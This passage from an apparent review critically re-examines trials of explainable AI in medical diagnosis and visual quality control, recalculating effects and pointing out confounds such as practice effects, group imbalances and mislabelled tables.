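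Written reasons had an overall advantage of 2.9 points over the prediction alone, which was not significant (P = 0.102). They added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. The trial's AI was right 83% of the time, above the roughly 58% at which written reasons would start to help on average.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written reasons raised accuracy by 9 points more than similar images and 11 points more than heatmaps. When the explanation was good, the three types of explanation did about equally well. Laypeople evidently had trouble telling a poor written explanation from a good one. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article about the study, reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations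 more convincing.

### What was significant for physicians

The physicians had a much harder task. They typed as many as three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with no medical history. Without AI, their first choice was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their choices was right in 16.1%. With AI, these figures rose to about 33% and 60%.

The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI would be right in about 79% of cases. On the full test set, its balanced accuracy for the study's four main diseases was only 47.8%, so physicians would probably gain less from it in practice.

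The next table shows the results for the physicians' first choice, in percentage points. The last two columns compare each group with the black-box group, after adjusting for the physicians' backgrounds.

| Aid | Gain from AI (95% interval) | Difference before AI | Difference after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) | – | – |
| Heatmap | 21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) | +6.0 | +1.8 |
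| Similar images | 21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) | +7.4 | +2.6 |
| Written reasons | 17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) | +7.0 | −1.1 |

All four gains are highly significant, so physicians did better with AI whichever aid they had. None of the differences between the aids is significant. In the largest, written reasons did 8.1 points worse than the prediction alone (interval −20.7 to +4.4). The preprint gives P = 0.268 for this difference in its text and 0.205 in its table, and the interval implies 0.205.

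Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". In this sample, that group (the black-box group) did improve most, but largely because it started lowest. Before anyone saw the AI's output, it was 6 to 7 points less accurate than the other groups, probably by chance. Afterwards, it was only about one point more accurate than the group given written reasons. The gap between these two groups is therefore eight points if we compare improvement, but one point if we compare final accuracy. Because both comparisons are fair on average and their results differ this much, the trial cannot rank the aids or show that explanations hold physicians back.

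The results for all three choices are similar. The gain was 36.9 points with written reasons and 45.0 with the prediction alone, and the difference was again not significant (P = 0.244). Readers of the preprint could easily miss this, because several rows in the table seem to have the wrong labels. The row labelled as written reasons shows a small positive effect (P = 0.037) that apparently belongs to a personality measure. The correct figures, which match the differences between the published gains, are a few rows higher.

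### Were the physicians resilient?

Wrong AI predictions hardly changed physicians' accuracy with any of the aids, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians withstood the AI's mistakes. But physicians were right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not drop much. Most of them would have got these cases wrong anyway, and replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's would not change their accuracy. Laypeople chose between two answers, so their accuracy could drop much more.

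A better test of over-reliance would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses. Their final accuracy does show that they often did not rank its correct diagnosis first. If the AI was right in 79% of cases and physicians' first choice was right in 33%, they ranked its diagnosis first in at most about 42% of the cases where it was right. Many more physicians listed it second or third. This looks more like a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first than skill at spotting its errors.

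A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives the claim some support. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). This measure has a similar weakness, because someone who ignores the AI and gets the hard cases wrong also counts as deferential.

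Showing the AI's output first did not significantly affect final accuracy in either experiment. Among physicians given written reasons, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's output came first, but with about 20 people in each group, that is a difference of about four physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, presents this as a vulnerability in physicians. The journal abstract says only that showing the diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

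### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians in their own specialty. The team included Stefan Feuerriegel, who also worked on the factory trial. Radiologists in the United States, 101 in total and with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge in late 2025. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnosis and had no time limit.

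A control group of 24 worked without AI. The other three groups saw output from GPT-4 in one of these formats:

- a single diagnosis, the "standard output" (24 radiologists)
- a differential diagnosis, which listed the five likeliest diagnoses with a short justification for each (30 radiologists)
- a chain of thought, which set out the reasoning step by step and ended in a diagnosis (23 radiologists)

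| Format | AI's own accuracy | Average length | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 63 words | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first suggestion), 80% (all five) | 209 words | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 189 words | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only step-by-step reasoning was significantly better than no AI. It also beat the differential diagnosis by 9.7 points (P = 0.004) and the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2, P = 0.040). The last comparison comes closest to testing explained AI against black-box AI, but its evidence is the weakest of the three. It would not remain significant after correction for even two comparisons, and its interval accounts for variation between radiologists but not between cases.

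The black-box arm was not purely black-box either, because the single diagnosis often came with a brief rationale, although this mostly repeated the case description. The trial therefore compared long explanations with short or missing ones, and may have underestimated the effect of explaining.

Spitzer and colleagues report that the findings hold after adjusting for experience, IT skills and other characteristics of the radiologists, but the article gives the same adjusted figure for two comparisons. It reports a 15.1-point advantage for step-by-step reasoning over no AI. It then gives 7.0 points (95% interval −0.9 to 14.9, P = 0.081) twice, once apparently for a comparison with the control group and once for step-by-step reasoning compared with the single diagnosis.

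The 7.0-point figure most likely compares the single diagnosis with no AI, because the adjusted gains for the three formats would then be 7.0, 3.9 and 15.1 points, which rank the formats in the same order as the unadjusted gains. Step-by-step reasoning would then have an adjusted advantage of 8.1 points over the single diagnosis, with no published interval. If the article is right that the figure compares step-by-step reasoning with the single diagnosis, the advantage is 7.0 points and no longer significant at the 5% level.

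Another analysis controls for decision time and for the length of the AI's output and of the radiologists' answers. With these controls, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the single diagnosis falls to 2.5 points, and the article reports no statistical test of that difference. But longer output is part of how step-by-step reasoning differs from a single diagnosis, so controlling for length may remove some of the effect the trial was supposed to measure.

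### Which diagnoses the radiologists followed

Spitzer and colleagues also measured how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. This corresponds to the rate of following correct advice when the AI was right and to over-reliance when it was wrong. They split the results by whether the explanation was correct. For the differential diagnosis, only the first suggestion counts.

| Format | Followed a right diagnosis (explanation correct / incorrect) | Followed a wrong diagnosis (explanation correct / incorrect) |
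|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% / 81.2% | 25.0% / 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 87.7% / 75.0% | 63.3% / 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% / 94.0% | no such cases / 30.4% |

The differential diagnosis produced by far the most over-reliance, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first suggestion was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list. The errors also occurred on different cases in different formats, and some may have been more plausible than others.

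The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians to "identify and correct potential errors". The figures fit that conclusion when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the differential diagnosis, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis. Radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% with the single diagnosis. There is also little sign that they checked the reasoning, since they followed correct diagnoses about equally often whether or not the reasoning was correct.

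### When the format changes the answer

A language model may reach a different answer when it writes out its reasoning first. In this trial, GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly with step-by-step reasoning and 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. The radiologists who saw the reasoning therefore had more accurate advice as well as a longer explanation, and the difference between the groups combines the two effects.

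The published percentages make it possible to estimate how much each contributed. They imply that radiologists followed 340 of 368 right diagnoses (92.4%) with step-by-step reasoning and 320 of 360 (88.9%) with the single diagnosis. The share of all cases that radiologists got right by following the AI is $pF$, the AI's accuracy times the following rate. It is 73.9% in the first group and 66.7% in the second. The difference is 7.2 points, the same as the whole advantage of step-by-step reasoning. It splits into two parts, with bars for the average of the two groups:

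$$\Delta(pF) = \underbrace{\bar{F}\,\Delta p}_{0.906\,\times\,5.0\,=\,4.5} + \underbrace{\bar{p}\,\Delta F}_{0.775\,\times\,3.5\,=\,2.7}$$

About 4.5 of the 7.2 points come from the one additional case that the AI got right. The 4.5 figure is an upper limit, because some radiologists would have solved that case despite a wrong suggestion. The other 2.7 points come from radiologists following the AI's correct diagnoses slightly more often, a difference well within the trial's margin of error.

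The additional correct case may have been luck. The difference between 15 and 16 correct cases is far from significant (P = 0.705), and the researchers ran GPT-4 at a setting that adds some randomness to its output, so another run could have removed or reversed the advantage.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to deal with the problem in two ways. First, they looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were either right in all formats or wrong in all of them. The percentages suggest only eight cases qualified. Accuracy on these was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

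The researchers object that this analysis leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. That is a fair objection, and eight cases with scores this high could hardly show an advantage. But in some of the excluded cases, the support made a difference because the AI gave one group the right answer and another group a wrong one.

Their second approach was a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. In it, step-by-step reasoning raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.7 compared with the single diagnosis (P = 0.016). This is the best evidence that the format itself helped, but the regression may overstate the benefit. About half of the 16 correct diagnoses that GPT-4 reached step by step seem to have come with faulty reasoning, compared with two of the 15 single diagnoses. Asking for more reasoning produces more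 faulty reasoning, so controlling for whether the explanation was correct could hide a drawback of the format.

Spitzer and colleagues call the differences in accuracy a strength of the study, because a hospital that changes the prompt also changes the diagnoses. The total effect is the relevant one for a hospital choosing between two prompts. But it does not show whether physicians need to see the reasoning, because the software could hide the model's reasoning and display only the conclusion.

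The researchers could therefore isolate the effect of the explanation by generating the step-by-step output once for each case, then showing one group all of it and the other group only the final diagnosis. Both groups would get the same diagnoses, and the explanation would still be the text that led to them. Xu and colleagues also kept the diagnoses identical, but their explanations came from GPT-4V, which produced reasons for the classifier's wrong labels as readily as for its right ones.

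### How far the two trials disagree

Written reasons reduced physicians' gains by 8.1 points in the skin trial, while step-by-step reasoning added 7.2 points in the radiology trial. The difference of about 15 points has a standard error of about 7, so it is barely significant. It is no longer significant after subtracting the 4.5 points that may come from the AI's additional correct diagnosis, so the two trials may not disagree.

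If they do, the content of the explanations may be one reason. The prompt for GPT-4V in the skin trial asked for short bullet points listing only criteria the model was "certain" of, which left no room for doubts or for signs that pointed to another disease. The radiologists saw an argument that linked the patient's symptoms to the scan. Whenever the argument's conclusion was wrong, the researchers also judged its reasoning to be wrong, so the radiologists could have found a flaw in it.

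The physicians' knowledge may matter too. Radiologists read CT scans daily, so they can check a claim about a scan against the scan itself. Primary care physicians who recognise one in nine skin conditions from a photograph have much less knowledge to check a claim against. Neither trial can separate the effect of expertise from the effects of the task or the type of explanation, because the skin trial had no specialists and the radiology trial had only radiologists.

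Both trials used versions of GPT-4 from early 2024. Newer models will make different mistakes and explain them differently, so the size of these effects may not carry over. Newer language models are also not necessarily the best source of the diagnosis. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 200 biopsied skin lesions, and each named the right diagnosis for about 42%. An image network from 2015, which Lynch had trained further on skin images, reached 62%. Developers may therefore continue to combine a specialised classifier with a language model that explains its predictions, as Xu and colleagues did. In that arrangement, a newer language model would still justify the classifier's mistakes, probably more convincingly.

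## Studies in which the same clinicians work with and without explanations

In the skin trial by Xu and colleagues, the physicians who saw only the AI's prediction were 6 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the other groups before the AI showed them anything. Chance differences like this are hard to avoid with about 20 people per group. Having every clinician work both with and without the explanation removes them, because each clinician's skill and care then affect both conditions equally. However, one condition usually comes before the other, and clinicians may do better the second time for reasons unrelated to explanations.

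### What the design gains and what it risks

Suppose readers' scores have a standard deviation of $s$ in each condition, and each reader's two scores have a correlation of $r$. If $N$ readers work both with and without explanations, the estimated effect has a variance of $2s^2(1-r)/N$. If the same $N$ readers are split into two equal groups, one for each condition, the variance is $4s^2/N$. A study with the same readers in both conditions therefore needs $(1-r)/2$ times as many readers for the same precision, or a quarter as many when $r = 0.5$.

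To see the risk, let $\tau$ be the effect of the explanation and $\pi$ the improvement that readers would show in a second round anyway, from practice or from remembering the cases. The average difference between explained and black-box AI is then

$$\tau + \pi \ \text{ (black-box AI first)} \qquad\qquad \tau - \pi \ \text{ (explained AI first)}$$

If half the readers work in each order, the average of the two differences is $\tau$. If everyone starts with black-box AI, the researchers can estimate only the sum $\tau + \pi$. Even with both orders, readers may learn from the explanations what to look for and keep looking for it afterwards, which would make explanations seem less useful than they are.

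Researchers can avoid separate rounds by randomly mixing the two conditions within one session, so that each reader gets an explanation for some cases and none for others. No reader sees a case twice, and practice helps readers equally in both conditions. Researchers can instead use fixed phases, in which every reader judges a set of cases without explanations, then judges the same set with them weeks later. The cases are then equally hard in both conditions, but the result still includes $\pi$.

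### Arrows on chest X-rays, in random order

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) asked each physician to judge eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Four of the X-rays, chosen at random for each physician, also had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. The researchers told about half the physicians that the advice came from an AI and the others that it came from a radiologist.

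A senior radiologist on the team, not an AI, wrote the advice and drew the arrows, and six other radiologists checked the material. The experiment therefore tested marks as good as an expert could make, and its results may not carry over to the heatmaps of a real system.

The analysis covers 222 physicians and six of the eight cases. One of the two excluded X-rays was normal, so it had nothing to mark, and the other appeared without arrows because of a technical fault. In a mixed-effects logistic regression, arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 (95% interval 1.37 to 3.85).

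The odds ratio of 2.30 applies only to advice labelled as human, because the model lets the effect of the arrows vary with the labelled source. For advice labelled as AI, the odds ratio is about 1.3 (2.30 multiplied by the interaction term of 0.57). For a non-radiologist at the start of their career and a case of average difficulty, the model predicts that arrows raise the chance of a correct answer from 85% to 93% if the advice is labelled as coming from a radiologist, but only from 92% to 94% if it is labelled as coming from an AI. The interaction was not significant (P = 0.139), so the effect may be the same for both labels. The estimate for advice labelled as AI is the most directly relevant to explained AI, but it is imprecise.

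Averaged over both labels, arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among physicians in internal and emergency medicine (P = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among radiologists (P = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-specialists benefited considerably. But the two gains differ by only 2.25 points, and the P-values imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for that difference, so the experiment does not show that non-specialists gain more than radiologists. Radiologists also had less room to improve, and on the hardest X-ray they too seemed to gain substantially from the arrows.

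A more basic limitation is that the advice was always correct. Physicians said whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, and the researchers counted agreement as accuracy. In the identity $A = pF + (1-p)O$, the AI's accuracy $p$ was 1, so the experiment measured the following rate $F$ but could not measure the overruling rate $O$. The result would have been the same whether the arrows helped physicians see the disease or only made the advice more convincing. Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice deliberately, because with only eight cases a single mistake might have led physicians to dismiss the adviser as incompetent. They also warn that their participants would probably have followed wrong advice, as many had in an earlier experiment with the same X-rays.

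### Three readings of the same moles

Fixed phases are common in dermatology and radiology, partly because they are easy to organise. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, judged whether magnified photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a nevus (a harmless mole). They worked first unaided, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation, with at least two weeks between phases. The researchers used the same images in the same order each time and did not tell the participants.

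The explanation named the visual features the AI had detected, such as "grey patterns", and outlined where it had found them. The AI had learned these features from dermatologists' annotations and classified a lesion as a melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma features. A dermatologist could check each named feature against the image, which isn't possible with a heatmap without words.

The preprint of the same title (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023) also reports the detection rate and specificity in each phase. Clinicians could choose "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" or "nevus (excise)", so the preprint gives results for both the diagnosis and the decision to remove the lesion.

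| | Unaided | Black-box AI | Explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Specificity | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas the clinician would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Harmless moles the clinician would leave in | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |

Clinicians' balanced accuracy rose by 6.1 points when they saw the AI's diagnosis alone, and by a further 0.9 points when they also saw an explanation (P = 0.34). With explanations, they detected more of the melanomas, but their specificity was lower. In signal detection terms, their discrimination hardly changed ($d'$ went from 1.22 to 1.26), but they became readier to call a lesion a melanoma ($c$ fell from 0.26 to 0.16). The decision to remove a lesion matters more for patients than its diagnosis. With explanations, clinicians chose to remove slightly more harmless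 moles but no more melanomas.

Pure persuasion would explain the 0.9 points just as well. Clinicians disagreed with the AI on 22.9% of images without explanations and 20.5% with them, so about a tenth of the disagreements disappeared. The AI's balanced accuracy was 81%. If the explanations had won people over in 10.5% of disagreements regardless of who was right, the expected gain would be

$$k\,(p - A) = 0.105 \times (81 - 72.3) = 0.9 \text{ points}$$

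Agreement with wrong predictions also rose, from 63.0% to 67.9%. The increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.126), but there is no evidence here that the explanations helped clinicians catch errors.

Trust in the AI and confidence in the diagnosis did rise significantly, by averages of 17.5% and 12.3%, Chanda and colleagues report. But on the clinicians' ten-point scales, average trust rose only from 6.72 to 6.96 and average confidence from 7.52 to 7.78, less than 4% each. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which gives great weight to ratings that started low.

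The explanations also stated whether the AI had found "strong" or "some" evidence for each feature, while the earlier phase gave no indication of the AI's certainty. In the unaided phase, clinicians had to select features from the same list that the AI later used and mark them on the images, so by the third phase they had practised the vocabulary of the explanations and seen each lesion twice. These differences further complicate the comparison, but they would probably favour the explained phase, which makes the lack of a significant gain in accuracy more telling.

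### A significant gain in the eye-tracking study

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), reached a different result. It dropped the unaided phase. Instead, 76 dermatologists first judged 16 images, half of them melanomas, with the AI's diagnosis alone. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images in the same order with the diagnosis and an explanation. Mean balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

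The standardised effect size was 0.29, the average gain of 2.8 points divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains, so that standard deviation must have been about 9.7 points. The 95% interval for the average gain runs from roughly 0.6 to 5.0 points. The published intervals for the two phases imply a correlation of about 0.66 between dermatologists' scores in one phase and their scores in the other. A study with two separate groups would have needed about 430 dermatologists in total to estimate the effect this precisely.

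Each image is worth 6.25 points, so a gain of 2.8 points is about one more correct image for every two dermatologists. Most participants recorded their gaze with a webcam, and their accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% (P = 0.018). The 25 who wore a dedicated eye tracker improved from 84.0% to 86.3% (P = 0.31). The two gains are similar, and the second P-value is higher because the group was smaller.

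Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the gain was significant this time. The new AI was more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its test images. Participants didn't have to rate their trust or confidence, and they saw only the AI's most certain explanation instead of all the features it had detected. These reasons are sensible, particularly the last, but the difference between the studies may need little explanation. The gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points differ by 1.9, with a standard error of about 1.5, so the two studies are compatible with the same modest effect.

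The changes to the AI also changed how its explanations related to its diagnoses. In the 2024 study, the AI used a fixed rule to derive the diagnosis from the features it detected. The new AI predicted the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs, so the features on the screen were no longer the steps it used to reach the diagnosis. They could still help a dermatologist look in the right place.

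### Could a second look explain it?

Everyone saw the explanations second, so the 2.8 points are $\tau + \pi$, the effect of the explanations plus the effect of practice. The lower end of the interval is 0.6 points, or one extra correct image for every ten dermatologists. If a second look alone raises accuracy by more than that, the data no longer show that the explanations helped.

Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first reading may have influenced the second. They argue that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, although the studies they cite concern radiology. Few participants are therefore likely to have remembered individual moles, but people can get better at a task without remembering particular cases. The researchers also list as a limitation that participants may have been more careful in one phase than in the other.

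In the last phase of the 2024 study, which was also a repeat reading, accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, so a large practice effect seems unlikely there unless the explanations lowered accuracy. However, this was the third reading, and the dermatologists may already have gained most of the benefit of practice. A control group that judged the images twice with the black-box AI would have been a much better check, because its improvement would have estimated $\pi$ directly. Reversing the order for half the dermatologists would have removed $\pi$ from the average.

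Clinicians made more fixations when they had explanations, but the gaze data don't show why. A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one spot. The table gives the average number per image.

| | Dermatologist agreed with AI | Dermatologist disagreed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box AI | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Explained AI | 16.7 | 22.7 |

At an average of 0.3 seconds each, the two or three extra fixations add up to less than a second. Some extra looking was inevitable because the screen with explanations had text and outlines that the other screen lacked. Still, the extra fixations suggest that the dermatologists did not ignore the explanations or hurry through images they had seen before.

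Dermatologists made over a third more fixations in both phases when they disagreed with the AI. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as a sign that dermatologists examine a case more deeply when the AI contradicts them. Difficult lesions could produce the same pattern, because dermatologists tend to inspect them longer and disagree with the AI about them more often. More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations, but experience did not predict who gained from the explanations (correlation −0.08). In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience in dermoscopy gained slightly more (correlation 0.2, P = 0.03), while Gaube and colleagues found the larger gain among non-specialists. These studies do not support any general rule about how expertise affects the benefit of explanations.

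### Retinal photographs and the time explanations take

Explanations that save time may be worthwhile even if they don't improve accuracy. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), six ophthalmologists looked for early diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The AI scored many small patches of each retinal photograph separately and averaged the scores, so the highest-scoring patches were the actual basis of its prediction. The explanation was a set of up to 12 boxes around such patches.

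The ophthalmologists judged 60 photographs unaided, 60 with the AI's prediction and confidence, and 60 with the prediction, confidence and boxes. The accuracy for moderate disease in the table can be calculated from the other published figures.

| | Unaided | Prediction and confidence | Prediction, confidence and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
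| Mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate disease (derived) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Djoumessi and colleagues report a 17.5% improvement in accuracy, which is the difference in percentage points between working unaided and working with the prediction, confidence and boxes. The prediction and confidence account for 14.7 of those points and the boxes for 2.8, or ten of 360 judgements. The boxes seem to have helped most with mild disease, where they added 11.7 points, but this difference was not significant either (P = 0.13). Djoumessi and colleagues nevertheless call the explanations most effective for difficult decisions, because only the version with boxes was significantly better than no AI on mild cases. That comparison does not test the boxes themselves, since the version with boxes also included the prediction and confidence.

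As in the first melanoma study, readers with explanations found more disease but correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy cases. One reason could be that outlines and boxes draw attention to possible signs of disease, while nothing on the screen points to signs of health.

The time saved, 4.2 seconds or about a quarter, is the clearest effect in the study. Early retinopathy consists of tiny spots that take time to find, and boxes shorten the search. Practice may also have contributed, because the paper numbers the task with boxes last and does not mention varying the order. But the ophthalmologists were no faster in the second task than in the first, which is some evidence against a steady practice effect.

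They were also faster with boxes when the AI was wrong, with no detectable change in accuracy, but that result comes from only 15 photographs per task. The paper reports that they were significantly more accurate with boxes on photographs the AI had classified correctly (P < 0.0001). This may be a misprint, because it is hard to reconcile with a net difference of only ten judgements overall and almost no difference when the AI was wrong.

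Three of the six ophthalmologists had co-written the paper and had earlier marked lesions to test how well the AI's boxes located them. They knew what the boxes were supposed to do, and with so few participants, their judgements had a large influence on the results. The statistical models also did not account for which ophthalmologist made each judgement, so the P-values do not reflect how much the boxes' effect varied between ophthalmologists.

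Explanations can also take extra time. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals who score sleep recordings to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that show up in the brain waves. The scorers did this manually, with black-box AI, and with transparent AI. They saw the AI's suggestions either from the start or only afterwards, as a check on their own marks.

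When the professionals used the AI as a later check, their median performance on individual arousals was about 30% better, in relative terms, with transparent AI than with black-box AI. The work took longer with transparent AI than with black-box AI, and longer with a later check than with help from the start, which most participants preferred. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

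The difference in speed between the two studies makes sense, because a box on a retinal image saves the clinician part of the search, while a scorer had to read the explanation of an arousal in addition to the recording itself. That explanation displayed up to ten signal channels over a minute of recording and showed which stretches had influenced the AI.

The 30% gain is much larger than any in the melanoma studies, but it comes from only eight people. Kraft and colleagues also count the AI's confidence scores and decision threshold as part of transparency, so the attributions may not account for the whole gain. AI assistance significantly outperformed unaided experts when measured against the standard used to train the AI. Scorers who adopt the AI's habits will do well against that standard, whether or not they have become better at recognising arousals. The researchers therefore built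 a second standard from the consensus of several annotators.

### A second reading without a black-box condition

All these studies let readers see the AI's answer without an explanation at some point, or at least, in Gaube's case, the same advice without arrows. The lung study by Das and colleagues did not, and its specialists also read every case twice. In a design like that, the change between the two readings has three parts:

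$$\text{second reading} - \text{first reading} = \text{effect of the prediction} + \text{effect of the explanation} + \text{effect of a second look}$$

Comparing clinicians' unaided results with their results using an AI's predictions and explanations together does not show how much of the change came from the explanations. The more accurate the AI is, the more of the change its predictions alone could account for. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports an AI that was right on 99% of its test images. A radiologist who is right on 95% of the same images unaided could gain 4 percentage points by copying the AI's answers, without looking at any explanation.

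Nady and colleagues write that explainable AI "significantly enhances the outcomes by incorporating feedback from radiologists". To show that explanations improve radiologists' own diagnoses, a study with two readings would have to give them only the AI's answers for a randomly chosen half of the images, and both answers and explanations for the other half.

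## Experiments with wrong AI advice and wrong explanations

An explanation would be most valuable if it let people catch an AI's mistakes, but an accurate AI like the one at Siemens makes too few mistakes for an ordinary trial to test this. Some researchers therefore introduce mistakes deliberately by writing wrong verdicts, training a model to be biased, or selecting cases that a real model got wrong. This also lets them control what kind of explanation goes with each mistake.

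That control matters because advice and explanations can be wrong independently of each other. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* left the AI's insulin doses unchanged but shuffled the explanations, so that each patient feature appeared with another feature's contribution. Experts then checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to make clinical sense.

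*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) calls a poor explanation of right advice "confusing", because it can lead people to reject a correct answer. A poor explanation of wrong advice is "revealing", because it can expose the mistake. A good explanation of wrong advice is "misleading". "Good" here means that radiologists rated the information in the explanation as mostly correct, which is possible even when the diagnosis is wrong, for example if the text accurately describes a shadow on the lung but names the wrong disease.

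### Misplaced boxes in a chocolate factory

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) simulated quality control in a chocolate factory. Participants looked at a photograph of a mould with 81 chocolate bars, one of which might have a small defect, and decided within five seconds whether the mould was faulty. Before each photograph, they saw the AI's verdict. In half of the experiment, they also saw a red box around the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The researchers wrote all the verdicts and placed all the boxes by hand.

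Thirty people took part in each of two experiments. The first used six kinds of fault, some much easier to see than others. The second used only fractures, the hardest to see, on a mould with even lighting. Half the participants started with the boxes and half without. The moulds in the two conditions matched, so the researchers could compare the same verdict with and without a box.

The table shows how errors and response times changed when participants had boxes. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

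| AI's verdict and box | Errors, experiment 1 | Errors, experiment 2 | Seconds, experiment 1 | Seconds, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault flagged, box on the fault | 19.3% → 5.0%* | 32.7% → 1.9%* | 1.6 → 1.1* | 3.2 → 1.2* |
| Fault flagged, box in the wrong place | 17.2% → 27.4%* | 29.3% → 54.1%* | 1.6 → 1.7 | 3.1 → 2.9 |
| Fault missed, no box | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% | 1.6 → 1.5 | 3.2 → 3.0 |
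| Intact mould passed, no box | 1.9% → 1.1% | 2.8% → 2.2% | 2.6 → 2.3* | 3.7 → 3.5* |
| Intact mould flagged, box on intact chocolate | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% | 2.9 → 2.4* | 4.1 → 3.1* |

Over all trials, the boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. Participants were also faster.

Boxes in the wrong place made people miss many more faults. In the second experiment, participants missed 29% of the faults when they knew only that the AI had flagged the mould, and 54% when a box marked an intact bar and the fault was elsewhere. The AI's verdict was right in both conditions, so anyone who accepted it would have made no errors, but the misplaced box gave people a reason to reject it. They did no better than when the AI had wrongly told them the mould was fine, so the misplaced box cancelled the whole benefit of the warning.

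The eye movements show how this happened. In the second experiment, participants spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. The share of trials in which they looked at the fault fell from 75% to 54%. This 21-point drop is nearly as large as the 25-point rise in errors, so most of the additional misses probably came from trials in which participants never looked at the fault. In the first experiment, search time fell from 1.2 to 0.7 seconds, and the share of trials in which participants looked at the fault fell from 86% to 76%. Response times hardly changed in either experiment because participants spent the time they saved inspecting the box.

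Few participants gave up searching entirely. Most searched for a while but stopped too early, and search times varied widely between participants. Müller and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known that a correct verdict can come with a wrong highlight, or that they may have been saving effort. They compare the task with recognising a dog in a photograph. If the AI said "dog" but highlighted the grass, nobody would conclude that there was no dog, because the dog is easy to see. Searching 81 chocolate bars for a fracture takes much longer, so it is tempting to stop when the highlighted box contains no fracture.

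The same habit helped when the AI flagged an intact mould. People looked at the box, saw intact chocolate and correctly passed the mould, up to a second faster than without a box. The explanation did not significantly reduce errors, because people already rejected more than 90% of these false alarms without it.

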